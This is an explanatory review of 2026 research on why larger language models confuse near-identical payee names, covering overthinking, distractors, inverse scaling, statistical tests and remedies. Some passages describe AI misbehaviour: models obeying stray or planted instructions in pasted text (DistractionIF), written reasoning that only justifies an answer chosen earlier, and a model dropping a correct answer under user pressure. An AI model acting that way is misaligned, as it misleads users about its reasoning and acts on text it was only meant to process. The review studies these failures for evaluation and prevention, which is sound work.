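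Signs of hesitation, like length, don't prove what caused an error. *Know When to Stop* (2026) examined 960 traces that a 4-billion-parameter model wrote on competition mathematics. Among traces of similar length, the wrong ones contained more recalculation and self-contradiction, but hard problems could still explain both the hesitation and the errors. *AbductionBench* (2026), which tests whether models can find the best explanation for some evidence, found more backtracking around the middle of wrong traces than of right ones. The wrong traces already contained more unresolved contradictions in their first steps, so the backtracking looks more like a result of earlier trouble than its cause.

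### Do large models err because they write too much?

Hakim's brevity study makes the strongest claim about size. It tested 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on problems from five public tests of mathematics, science, reading and common sense. On the 115 selected problems (7.7% of 1,485), models with up to 10 billion parameters beat those with at least 70 billion by more than five percentage points, and by 28.4 points on average.

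Hakim attributes the gap to wordiness. On these problems the large models wrote 202 tokens on average and the small ones 127, although the large models' answers contained slightly fewer distinct steps. These were ordinary answers, because the prompts didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning. Hakim then gave the 115 problems to three small and four large models with three different prompts:

| Prompt | Small models | Large models | Gap |
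|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 points |
| Brief answer | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 |
| Answer only | 69.5% | 61.7% | 7.8 |

The study also includes a rise from 41.5% to 67.2% for a single model, Llama-3.1-405B. Readers can easily mistake this for the group result, especially because 41.5% is also the average for all the large models in the first part of the study.

Brief answers put the large models ahead by 7.7 points on the mathematics problems and by 15.9 points on one of the two science sets. Both large and small models did worse in the "answer only" row than with brief answers, which suggests that some reasoning helps.

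But the prompts differ in more than length. For multiple-choice problems, the usual prompt contained only the question and the word "Answer", while the brief one asked for a letter and one sentence of explanation. A program then searched each response for a letter and marked it wrong if it found no clear answer. So the brief prompt might have helped the large models partly by getting them to answer in a form the program could read. It may also have kept some answers from reaching the 512-token limit.

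The reading test was the only one on which the gap didn't shrink, which fits this suspicion. Its usual prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No", while the prompt meant to make answers brief allowed ten words and asked for a reason. Hakim's explanation, which is also possible, is that a model has to elaborate to combine sentences from a passage.

Hakim checked 200 responses by hand and found that the program had read 98.5% of them correctly. That is reassuring for the study as a whole, but less so for 115 problems chosen because large models had scored badly on them, since misread answers would tend to be more common among them.

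### Problems chosen because small models won

Some of Hakim's gap is probably luck. Suppose that 10 small and 11 large models, the numbers Hakim reports, each have an independent 70% chance of solving any problem. The small models would still lead by more than five points on about 45% of the problems, and their average lead on those would be about 18 points. Real models tend to fail on the same problems, and large ones are better on the whole, so this isn't an estimate of Hakim's error. But selection alone can clearly produce a sizeable gap. Chance may have had an even larger effect in the study, because its own list of models includes only four with 70 billion parameters or more.

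Repeating the usual prompt wouldn't reveal the role of luck, because Hakim's models always chose the most probable token and should give the same answers again. Any new wording, brief or not, could change some answers and move both groups back towards their normal accuracy.

One good argument against luck as the whole explanation is that the small models' accuracy fell by only 3.1 points with the new prompt, while the large models' accuracy rose by 26.3. If the small models had mainly been lucky, their accuracy should have dropped noticeably. The brief prompts probably did help the large models, whether by reducing reasoning or by making the answer format clearer.

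Hakim could have confirmed the result convincingly by selecting the problems with one group of models and measuring the gap with another, or by trying the brief prompts on new problems, but did neither. Hakim tested the brief prompts only on the 115 problems that had suggested them, so their effect on the other 1,370 is unknown. Hakim does acknowledge that the large models in this test had an unusually wide gap, which makes the two-thirds reduction an upper bound.

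### Watching an answer change

To find when a model's answer changes, we can stop its reasoning trace after each sentence and force it to answer immediately. This is more direct than comparing short and long answers, which can't show when the change happened. It gives a sequence of answers A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer before any reasoning and Aₙ is the answer after all of it.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, did this for several tasks, including one in which a model has to pick a tool from a fixed list. The table gives the share of cases in which the answer never changed:

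| Model | Choosing a tool | Calculating a number |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 97.7% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.4% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.4% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 99.0% | 31.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 93.0% | 8.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 87.3% | 9.9% |

Reasoning often changed the answer to a calculation but seldom changed the choice of tool. Across all tasks and models, roughly half of the reasoning tokens came after the last change, so most of the overthinking here wasted tokens without changing the answer. Changes of tool didn't become steadily more common as models got larger, but they rose from 7.0% to 12.7% of cases when GPT-OSS-20B worked at high effort.

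If models choose payees the way they choose tools, a model that returns the wrong Northgate would usually have picked it before writing its paragraph. The comparison may well not hold, because these tools weren't chosen for having similar names and the prompts weren't built to mislead. Datta and colleagues also don't report how many changes were from a right tool to a wrong one.

*Thinking Past the Answer* does count harmful changes, though on much harder questions. Its harmful overthinking rate is the share of questions for which some partial reasoning trace gives the right answer but the complete trace gives a wrong one. The rate was 22.1% for Qwen3 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Reasoning still raised the model's accuracy overall, from 37.0% to 55.8%.

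The model would have scored 77.9% if it had always stopped at its first right answer. No real system can reach this ceiling, since stopping there requires the answer key. The figure also includes lucky guesses, because a model that keeps switching among four options will often land on the right one. The researchers reply that harmful changes were more common on questions without options, where lucky guesses are rarer. This suggests that guessing doesn't fully explain the result.

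One of the researchers' examples involves a choice between named candidates. Asked which animal's numbers would fall if gulls disappeared, a model first correctly answered krill. It then switched to herring, although it wrote in its own explanation that herring would increase. Across the image-based tests, changes from right to wrong came mainly from faulty logic or misread images, and seldom from arithmetic. Stopping the reasoning early, once the answer had stayed the same for five steps, lowered average accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%.

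*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) looks at image questions that a 7-billion-parameter model eventually got wrong. The right option started slightly ahead, with an average score of 0.285 against 0.268. By a quarter of the way through the reasoning, the wrong option had taken the lead, which it then kept. This resembles the second meaning of overthinking, but the right option's early lead was too small to count as a settled choice. The analysis also includes only wrong answers, so the wrong option was bound to be ahead by the end.

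Some published counts of how often longer reasoning turns right answers wrong aren't usable. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter model on 60 competition problems with increasing amounts of reasoning. Between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, the paper counts 79 changes from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right, a net loss of 55 right answers. But the model had only about 33 right answers to lose, and its reported accuracy fell by just 0.9 points over this range.

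### When the written argument isn't the cause

As the Yu-Gi-Oh! example suggested, reasoning that supports the wrong name may only justify a choice the model had already made.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for such early choices inside the models. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity partway through the reasoning. A second language model tried to identify the answer from the same partial trace. On general-knowledge questions, the probes could often identify the answer almost from the beginning, long before the trace revealed it. On GPQA, both methods became more accurate together as the reasoning continued, which suggests that the models were still working out the answer as they wrote.

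On the general-knowledge questions, the probe was accurate very early in the largest model (671 billion parameters). In the smallest (1.5 billion), it stayed near chance at first and improved sharply only in the second half. Results were similar across the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Copying a name from a list is also easy, so a larger model would probably settle on a payee early, and the paragraph after that would have less influence. The early choice could still be wrong, since the probes predict the model's final answer whether or not it is correct.

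Some of the hesitation in a model's written reasoning is real. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probes also detected a large internal shift. It was less clear whether the written and internal changes happened at the same moment. A model that writes that the clerk probably mistyped may have been undecided, but that sentence may not have settled its choice.

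Changing a model's reasoning text is a better test of whether it affects the answer than reading it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, replaced steps that models had written after the answer appeared to be settled. Accuracy changed by 0.2 percentage points, which is consistent with no effect. However, their measure tracks the probability of the correct answer, so it can't identify when a model settles on a wrong one.

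Reasoning can help even when it doesn't make sense. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), researchers trained models on grade-school mathematics problems paired with worked solutions to unrelated problems. The models never produced a valid worked solution, yet they correctly answered 82% of problems like those in their training. So a change in accuracy when reasoning is turned off doesn't prove that the content of the reasoning was responsible.

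A model can also reason correctly and still give the wrong answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes multiple-choice questions where a model's reasoning reached the right option, but it then gave a wrong one under pressure from the user. In 84% of these cases, the right letter was still the most probable one immediately after the reasoning. The harm was concentrated in rounds where the user had suggested a specific wrong letter. Similarly, a model might correctly conclude that it should pay Northgate Supply Ltd but still pay Northgate Supplies Ltd because the clerk had mentioned supplies.

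### What would show that reasoning caused the wrong name

Comparing a model with reasoning on and off requires running each request many times in both settings. Models that sample tokens give different answers from run to run, so even two sets of runs without reasoning will differ on some names. To show that reasoning causes errors, it has to turn more right answers into wrong ones than this ordinary variation does, and the comparison should also count the errors that reasoning corrects.

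The next step is to test the suspect sentence. Take a trace that ends with the wrong firm and stop it just after the sentence about the clerk's typing. Make a second copy in which a neutral sentence of similar length replaces it, and let the model finish both copies many times. Then

effect of the sentence = P(wrong name | original sentence) − P(wrong name | neutral sentence)

Suppose the model picks Northgate Supplies Ltd in 60% of the continuations with the original sentence and in 6% with the neutral one. The original sentence then raises the chance of the error by 54 percentage points. If the figures are instead 60% and 58%, the sentence has little effect, and the model had mostly made its choice earlier. Repeating the test without the note about last month's payment would show whether the note led to the argument.

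This would establish a cause in one model. To show that reasoning does more harm in larger models, one would need a larger and a smaller model with the same training, each with reasoning on and off. If *e* is the share of wrong names, the quantity of interest is

D = (e_large,on − e_large,off) − (e_small,on − e_small,off)

Suppose reasoning raises the larger model's error rate from 3% to 9% and the smaller model's from 3% to 4%. D, the difference between these increases, is 5 percentage points, so reasoning harms the larger model more. If both rates rise by 6 points, D is zero. Reasoning would then cause both models to choose wrong names, but it wouldn't explain why the larger one makes more errors.

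## Do larger models cope better or worse with other kinds of distractor?

The note about last month's payment is one kind of distractor. A prompt can also contain stray instructions, documents about something else, or a candidate that is more famous than the right one. No published experiment compares how well larger and smaller models handle a note like the clerk's, but researchers have tested several of the other kinds.

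Whether size helps depends on the distractor. In one family of models, the larger ones followed stray instructions more often. Larger models rely less on cues such as a candidate's fame or position, and unrelated text seems to harm their performance less. They have little or no advantage when the added text resembles the question, the closest of these cases to near-identical names.

### Stray instructions

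People often paste emails, drafts or logs into a prompt and ask a model to translate or summarise them. This text can include remarks that look like commands, such as "Output as JSON" left over from a web page. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DistractionIF, a test of whether models ignore such remarks.

Each test item has one task, such as extracting names and dates, and a text containing three stray instructions from a pool of more than 40. Examples include writing a poem, keeping to a word limit and replying in English, and the instructions are worded like to-do notes or forwarded messages rather than attacks. A model passes only if it does the task, keeps the format and ignores all three instructions. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the researchers checked 200 of its verdicts for each of several models.

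In the Qwen3 family with thinking off, the average pass rate fell from 65.97% at 0.6 billion parameters to 37.6% at 235 billion. The rate fell whether the instruction came in the same message as the text, in a later message or in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions. Qwen3-8B averaged 59.1%, apparently also without thinking, so most of the fall came above 8 billion parameters.

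The all-or-nothing scoring makes the gap look wider than it would for a single stray instruction. If every failure came from a stray instruction and the three acted independently, the smallest model would follow each one about 13% of the time and the largest about 28%, still about twice as often.

Su and colleagues suggest that small models treat the pasted text as one flat block, while large models look for its "true body" and read the rest as guidance. The clerk's larger model does something similar when it reads a meaning into the payment note.

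It's debatable whether all of these failures are errors. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to write the texts with remarks that a reader would be half inclined to follow. A human assistant given such a message might well ask whether the remarks applied. As with the summaries that restored altered names, some of the larger models' failures may come from a different interpretation of what the user wants.

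To look for a cause, the researchers measured *perplexity*, which is low when a model finds a text probable:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

They took 131 answers in which the 235-billion-parameter model had failed completely, paired each with a correct answer, and divided the failed answer's perplexity by the correct answer's. The ratio was 2.24 for the 0.6-billion model, 1.45 for the 8-billion model and 1.30 for the 32-billion model. All three assigned higher probability to the correct answers on average, but the margin was smaller for the larger models.

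One weakness of this explanation is that the bad answers came from the largest Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, while the good ones came from Gemini. Larger Qwen3 models probably write more like the largest one, so they would assign its answers a higher probability whether or not those answers followed a stray instruction. Using correct answers from the same 235-billion-parameter model would have made the comparison fairer.

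Thinking lowered the pass rate in *dense* Qwen3 models of up to about 32 billion parameters, which use all their parameters for every token, but raised it in the three *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of this design difference from that of size with their data. But one of the models that thinking helped has 30 billion parameters in total, slightly fewer than the largest dense model it harmed, so total size alone doesn't explain the pattern.

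Larger size doesn't seem to make the weakness unavoidable either. After extra training on 2,000 examples, Qwen3-8B averaged 69.3%, higher than the 0.6-billion-parameter model. The leading proprietary models also generally did better than the others, though none ignored every stray instruction.

### Obeying a note is not confusing two names

Suppose the clerk asks the model to pay Northgate Supply Ltd and forwards an email that ends, "Use Northgate Supplies for all stationery." If the model pays Northgate Supplies Ltd, it may have read both names correctly but treated a sentence written for someone else as an instruction. It would probably make the same mistake if the email had recommended a company with a dissimilar name, such as Harbour Foods plc.

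The note about last month's payment contains no instruction, so the model has to infer that the clerk meant the other firm. A model can also copy every name correctly but wrongly obey the instruction "Output as JSON".

DistractionIF therefore doesn't measure how often larger models confuse names. Its results do suggest that a larger model may act on text it should only have processed, and the Northgate story depends on a model doing this.

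### Unrelated documents, old chats and lookalikes

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added text that was no help at all to questions from 11 existing tests of document search, reasoning, alignment and tool use. They compared the original questions with three noisy versions:

- A random document precedes the question.
- An unrelated conversation between a user and a chatbot precedes it.
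- A *hard negative* precedes it, which is a text that a language model has written to look relevant to that particular question without helping to answer it.

The unrelated conversation is a bit like the clerk's chat about office supplies an hour earlier, while the hard negative is more like the note about last month's payment because it seems relevant to the task.

All seven models lost accuracy, and hard negatives usually did the most damage. The most striking figure is an 80.6% fall for an 8-billion-parameter model, but it depends heavily on the type of average. Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which for *n* scores is

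H = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

A single score near zero lowers this average sharply. Much of the drop comes from one customer-service test, where the model's score fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. The ordinary average of the same 11 scores fell by 45%.

The type of average also affects the comparison between sizes. The best pair for this is Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, both in versions that always reason before answering. These are their losses relative to the original questions, with the ordinary averages recomputed from the published scores:

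| Added text | 4B, harmonic mean | 30B, harmonic mean | 4B, ordinary average | 30B, ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random document | 22.6% | 15.2% | 21.9% | 14.3% |
| Unrelated chat | 20.4% | 16.1% | 18.0% | 15.4% |
| Hard negative | 43.9% | 40.5% | 35.8% | 36.3% |

The larger model was better at ignoring unrelated text. With hard negatives, it had a small advantage on one average and none on the other. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost a slightly larger share of its score to hard negatives than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash (38.3% against 35.4%), although it still scored higher. So size seems to help less when a distractor looks relevant.

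Two pairs of models are weak evidence for this, and another result in the paper suggests the opposite. In the training experiments, which seem to use other versions of the two Qwen models, the larger model handled hard negatives much better than the smaller one before training. The larger model scored 45.5% with random documents and 41.6% with hard negatives, while the smaller one dropped from 35.7% to 24.6%.

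Lee and colleagues also state that random text can make models behave less ethically, but their example doesn't support this. They cite Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on BBQ, a test of social bias, which fell from 94.0% to 60.5%. In their results table, that drop occurred with hard negatives, while random documents lowered the score only to 90.0%.

The researchers also grouped the added texts by how closely they resembled the question. As the resemblance increased, accuracy fell and reasoning grew longer, which they describe as inverse scaling with reasoning length. But a confusing text, like a hard question, could cause both the longer reasoning and the errors. The groups probably also contain different kinds of text, with random documents mostly in the low-similarity groups and hard negatives mostly in the high-similarity ones.

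The added text also makes the prompt longer, which may hurt performance on its own. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Their performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the prompts grew, even when the added text was only blank space. Some of the harm from random documents may therefore come from their length. A test of the clerk's note would need a control prompt with neutral text of the same length.

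*Lost in the Noise* found that Qwen3-4B attended much more to the distractor when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. The questions were simple arithmetic with irrelevant numbers, much like the apple and the orange. By contrast, Chen found that when models chose the wrong tool, the right tool usually drew the most attention. Being distracted by a passage and choosing the wrong item from a list may be different failures inside the model, although the two studies used different models and measures.

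A payment assistant would probably be an agent that looks things up itself, which may increase the risk. When Lee and colleagues gave their models tools for searching and calculating, accuracy improved on the original questions but fell on the noisy ones. The researchers think that agents rely on whatever their tools return and carry early mistakes into later steps.

### Fame, order and association

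A distractor can also be a feature of the candidates that is irrelevant to the question. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* looked for three such cues in questions like which of two rivers is longer. A model could recall both lengths and compare them, or it could favour the more famous river, the one mentioned first, or the one whose name is more closely associated with words like "longest".

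The experiment covered ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and ten quantities, from the height of buildings to the heat of chilli peppers. The researchers asked about each pair in 12 ways, covering both orders. Fame often does point to the right answer, because people know Mount Everest for being the tallest mountain. So they selected a set of comparisons in which each cue was right exactly half the time, independently of the others, and calculated

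risk ratio = P(correct | the cue favours the right answer) / P(correct | the cue favours the wrong answer)

A ratio of 1 means the cue makes no difference. Order had the strongest effect of the three cues in every model. Qwen3-1.7B had a ratio of almost 2 for order, so it was nearly twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it chose more often. At all sizes, the ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for fame and about 1.05 to 1.15 for association.

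Fame still influenced larger models, but they made more use of the numbers they knew. A simple formula based only on the three cues predicted the smallest models' choices better than their own estimates of the two quantities did, while for larger models the estimates were the better predictor.

Better knowledge doesn't explain the larger models' advantage. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B recalled the quantities more accurately than some much bigger models, but they were worse at the comparisons. The 32-billion-parameter models tended to use their own estimates when the two were far enough apart for even rough figures to settle the question. The 1-billion-parameter models showed almost no such tendency.

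Thinking raised the accuracy of the Qwen3 models by 5 to 9 points. But in many of the traces the researchers read, the model seemed to choose an answer before recalling any numbers, and then to produce numbers to justify it.

If this carries over to vendor lists, a larger model should be less likely to pick a firm because it comes first or is well known. The comparison isn't exact, because these models had to draw on their prior knowledge, while the clerk's model has to rely on the prompt. A model that gives more weight to prior knowledge could be worse at that, as the experiments with altered names suggest.

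### Correct sentences that look like mistakes

Larger models did worse in a study where the distractor was the beginning of a sentence. Cao and Schuler (2025), in *Are Larger Language Models Better at Disambiguation?*, gave models openings such as "The householder told the builder that he had arranged to pay that the bill". Most readers first take "that he had arranged to pay" as what the builder was told, but the words "that the bill" rule this out. If the sentence ended "was fair", it would mean that the householder had arranged to pay the builder and told the builder that the bill was fair. Linguists call these *garden-path sentences* because they mislead the reader at first.

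For each of 30 openings, the researchers collected 50 continuations from every model in their sample, which covered the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, Pythia and Llama-2 families. A grammar-checking program classified each continuation as grammatical or ungrammatical, and it was right for 98 of the 100 that the researchers checked. Larger models wrote fewer grammatical continuations. One ungrammatical continuation ended "that the bill in two weeks", as if the second "that" weren't there.

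A follow-up test with a shortened opening, "The householder had arranged to pay that the bill", suggests why. This opening has no obvious grammatical ending. Larger models more often treated the extra "that" as a typo and wrote something like "to the landlord", while smaller models more often ignored the beginning and started a new clause. In the full sentence, larger models may have wrongly treated the second "that" as a typo too, although it is correct there.

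This resembles the clerk's story, in which a larger model treats correct wording as a mistake because the wider context suggests something else. Cao and Schuler warn that smaller models may just give more weight to the last few words, rather than process the grammar better.

The evidence is fairly weak, though. A third experiment, in which models had to prefer "himself" or "herself", showed the same trend, but only at p < 0.1. The two Llama-2 models did about as well there as the small GPT-2 and OPT models, so the trend may reverse at larger sizes. The main result has a much lower p-value (p < 0.005), but that test checks only whether the slope could arise if all the models were equally accurate, not whether it would reappear in other model families.

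### When nobody adds a distractor

Larger models can also lose to smaller ones on ordinary test questions. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, tested 19 models that answer questions about images. The models came from four families, had between 1 and 241 billion parameters, and answered 29,386 questions each with thinking off. The researchers divided the tests into subtasks, such as jigsaw puzzles or organic chemistry, and compared every smaller model with every larger one in its family:

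net = questions only the smaller model got right − questions only the larger model got right

These are the breaks and repairs when moving from the smaller model to the larger one. A comparison counted as inverse scaling if the subtask had at least 20 questions and breaks exceeded repairs by at least 5.

Larger models did worse than smaller ones in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. This happened in at least three of the four model families on 13 subtasks, and in exactly two families on another 29. In one jigsaw test, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL was right 84.0% of the time and the 30-billion version only 60.0%. Only the smaller model was right on 45 of the questions, and only the larger one on 9. The 30-billion model is a mixture of experts, but Saxena and colleagues still found 193 cases and eight of the recurring subtasks when they compared only dense models.

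Chance must account for some of the 375 cases. Two equally good models that disagree on 20 questions would meet the threshold about 13% of the time. Only 133 have a p-value below 0.05, even without correcting for the number of comparisons, and Saxena and colleagues treat these p-values as exploratory. The subtasks that recur across model families are stronger evidence than the total.

Accuracy also rarely fell steadily as models grew. In 87% of the affected combinations of family and subtask, it went both up and down. Most of these results therefore don't support a rule that smaller models are better, even for a single subtask. On most of the complete tests, the largest model in each family came first or close to it.

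This study provides little evidence about distractors, but it is relevant to choosing a model for the clerk. An overall score can hide a subtask on which the larger model is worse, and copying vendor names could be one. Saxena and colleagues also mention a 2025 study by Bae and colleagues, in which distracting images reduced accuracy without lengthening the models' reasoning.

### How long do these weaknesses last?

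Many documented weaknesses fade within a couple of years. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They called a finding expired if the trend across models had reduced the effect to a fifth of its original size or less. By September 2026, 22 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had grown stronger.

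The expired findings include trouble locating facts in the middle of long prompts and a tendency to abandon correct answers when challenged. Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news article about the study, that models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic about six weeks after researchers described the problem. Models still follow planted instructions and invent package names, but less than they used to. So the newest models probably obey fewer stray instructions than the Qwen3 models did, but they are unlikely to ignore all of them.

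Queen and Zou track the effects by release date, not by model size. A weakness can fade in all models while the difference between large and small ones remains. For example, if a larger model's error rate falls from 9% to 1.5% and a smaller one's falls from 6% to 1%, the larger model still makes 50% more errors.

Findings are also often out of date when they appear. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models, most of them journal articles. The median model was 15.6 months old at publication. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post about Queen and Zou's work, Turner (2026) cites an April 2026 article that draws conclusions about generative AI in general from tests of GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

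The garden-path result is the least safe to apply to current models, because it comes from models released between 2019 and 2023. The entity comparisons used models from 2023 to 2025. The newest models in the other three studies date from the second half of 2025, but DistractionIF's main result comes from Qwen3, which is older. These results are weaker evidence about how size affects today's leading models than about the models tested, though anyone who runs an older open-weight model may still see the same errors.

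The table gives the direction of the size effect for each kind of distractor:

| Task | Distractor | Sizes tested | Larger models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing a text (Su and colleagues) | Stray instructions | 0.6 to 235 billion | Worse |
| Eleven mixed tests (Lee and colleagues) | Unrelated documents or chats | 4 and 30 billion | Better |
| The same tests | Text resembling the question | 4 and 30 billion | About the same, or better |
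| Comparing two quantities (*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*) | Fame, order, association | 1 to 32 billion | Better |
| Continuing a sentence (Cao and Schuler) | A misleading beginning | GPT-2 to Llama-2 | Worse |
| Questions about images (Saxena and colleagues) | None added | 1 to 241 billion | Better overall, worse on some subtasks |

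## How can one find the cause of such an error and prevent it?

To find the cause, researchers would have to give the same requests to several sizes of one model family and change one thing at a time. Prevention can begin before the cause is known. If a request contains a listed name exactly, ordinary software can find it without a model. Otherwise, asking the user is safest, but it can also delay many requests that the model would have handled correctly.

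### A test of all three claims

To test whether larger models mix up near-identical names because they overthink, one has to vary model size, the similarity of the names and whether thinking is on. The dense Qwen3 models would suit this test because they range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and users can switch their thinking off.

Each test item is a vendor list, with a line about what each firm sells, and a payment request. Three things vary:

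- The right firm, Vornell Supply Ltd, has a rival on the list called either Vornell Supplies Ltd or Haskett Foods plc.
- The request either gives the right firm's exact name or only describes the firm.
- The prompt contains either a note about last month's payment to the rival or a neutral note of the same length.

Counting both thinking on and thinking off, there are 16 versions of each item for every model. The firms are invented, so no model can have learned anything about them. But "Supplies" is still a familiar word, so some pairs should consist entirely of made-up words, such as Vornell Tarpex and Vornell Tarpix. Each name in a pair should be the right answer half the time, and the list should be in random order.

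The possible explanations predict different errors on requests that contain the exact name:

| Explanation | Predicted errors |
|---|---|
| The names are too alike | Fall when the rival has a dissimilar name |
| Prior knowledge favours one name | Lean towards the more familiar word, even with thinking off, and mostly disappear with made-up words |
| The note misleads the model | Disappear with the neutral note, but not with dissimilar names |
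| Reasoning spoils the choice | Rise when thinking is on, with more breaks than repairs |
| The model prefers a position | Follow the position in the list, whatever the names |

More than one of these can be true. The full claim holds only if thinking adds more errors in the larger models than in the smaller ones, and mainly when the names are alike. All three parts would be true if, for example, thinking raised the largest model's error rate from 2% to 8% with similar names but left it at 2% with dissimilar ones, while the smallest model stayed near 3% throughout.

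If the larger models do worse than the smaller ones on exact names but better on descriptions, they probably infer too readily, like the larger model in the toy calculation.

### Is 40 against 25 a real difference?

Suppose two of the models answer the same 1,000 requests. There are 40 that only the smaller model gets right and 25 that only the larger one gets right. The larger model's accuracy is therefore 1.5 percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

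The usual test for such pairs is one that Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, according to *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018). It ignores the 935 requests on which both models were right or both wrong, because these reveal nothing about which is better. If *b* and *c* are the two kinds of disagreement, the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 25)² / 65 = 3.46

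This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06, meaning that two equally accurate models would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. The difference is therefore not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but the result doesn't show that the models are equally accurate either.

If the models kept disagreeing at the same rates, a test of 2,000 requests would produce 80 and 50 disagreements. The statistic would then be 6.92, with p about 0.009. The gap would still be 1.5 points, but we could rule out chance fairly confidently.

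*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a more cautious version, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. Here, that gives p-values of about 0.08 and 0.01 and changes neither conclusion. An exact calculation is better when there are few disagreements. In an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), one method fixes 8 of 20 items and breaks 1, which gives an exact p-value of 0.04.

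The test also assumes that the requests are independent. If 1,000 requests reuse 50 pairs of names, one pair that the larger model always gets wrong produces 20 breaks by itself. And 16 versions at several sizes allow many comparisons. Some will fall below 5% by chance, so the researchers should choose the main comparison before they see any results.

### Errors of measurement that look the same

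A statistically solid gap can still come from the way the researchers ran or scored the test.

The correct answer may be ambiguous. If two people who read the request and the list disagree about the payee, the larger model's answer may be a reasonable reading even though it was marked as an error, and the item should be removed from the test.

A strict parser, the program that extracts the model's answer, can reject correct answers. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) reports that the researchers' parser missed correct mathematical answers in unfamiliar formatting, which exaggerated the harm they were measuring. They switched to a language model as the judge. That is risky for near-identical names, because a lenient judge might accept "Supplies" for "Supply". It would be safer to record whether each answer names the right firm, the rival or neither, and to read the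 last group by hand.

Truncated output causes a similar problem. A model that reasons at length may reach its token limit before it gives its final choice, and a poorly written parser might then record the last firm mentioned in the reasoning as the answer. These cases need to be counted separately.

If the correct firm is always listed first, a smaller model that tends to pick the first candidate will seem to copy names accurately.

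A single prompt format can also produce apparent inverse scaling. In the forum thread *Need feedback on my research*, a user reported that Qwen2.5-3B was worse at reproducing supplied information than the 0.5B and 1.5B versions. Someone else found a similar pattern in a small, informal copying test. The 3B model often started from the second or third record and copied everything after that correctly. Small changes to the wording or the record labels fixed many of these cases, so a problem with one prompt could easily be mistaken for a general weakness in copying.

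Default settings may also contribute to the error, according to the same reply. The official Qwen2.5 models come with a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse words that have already appeared. The penalty therefore works against copying, and its strength differs between model sizes.

Finally, the tiers of a product family can differ in their *post-training*, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A gap between two tiers may therefore come from post-training rather than size. A gap that recurs in several families would be stronger evidence for an effect of size.

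### Look the name up first

If the request contains a listed name exactly, the simplest remedy is for the program to search for it before calling the model. The choice then doesn't depend on how the model interprets "Northgate Supply Ltd". The program should take the longest listed name it finds, because a request to pay Northgate Supply Ltd (Scotland) also contains the name Northgate Supply Ltd.

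Allen and Hatfield tested a version of this for sanctions screening. Their program looks for an exact match first. If there is none, it calculates a similarity score from 0 to 100, treats pairs below 45 as different and pairs above 98 as the same, and sends only the rest to a language model. For 400 comparisons, this cut the larger models' average running time from 180 to 99 seconds with almost the same accuracy. The researchers chose the two cutoffs by looking at their own results, so another list might need different ones.

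The high upper cutoff matters for near-identical names. Northgate Supply Ltd and Northgate Supplies Ltd have 20 and 22 characters, including spaces, and share 19 of them in the same order. A common similarity score for them is 2 × 19 / 42, or about 90.5 out of 100. A program that accepted any score above 90 would treat the two firms as one.

If the clerk types the wrong name, a lookup sends the payment to the wrong firm, and so does a model that only copies the name. Avoiding this requires inference from other evidence, such as an invoice number that belongs to the other Northgate. People also usually use context to work out who is meant. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) gives the example of friends who mention a Stephen. If asked which one, they are more likely to say where he went to school than to recite his tax number.

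But a model that overrides exact names has to do so very selectively. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests name the wrong firm. The lookup gets those 10 wrong. A model that corrects 8 of them does better overall only if it wrongly changes fewer than 8 of the other 990 names, or about 0.8% of them. The larger model in the earlier toy calculation wrongly changed 4% of names.

A sensible compromise is to keep the lookup's answer as the default and let the model flag a possible error but not change the payee. An invoice number that belongs to another firm would be a good reason to stop and ask the clerk, but last month's payment would not.

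### Restrict the output to listed names

*Constrained decoding* makes a model answer only with names on the list. At each step, software blocks every token that couldn't continue an allowed answer and scales up the probabilities of the rest. This prevents invented names, but it doesn't help the model choose between the two Northgates.

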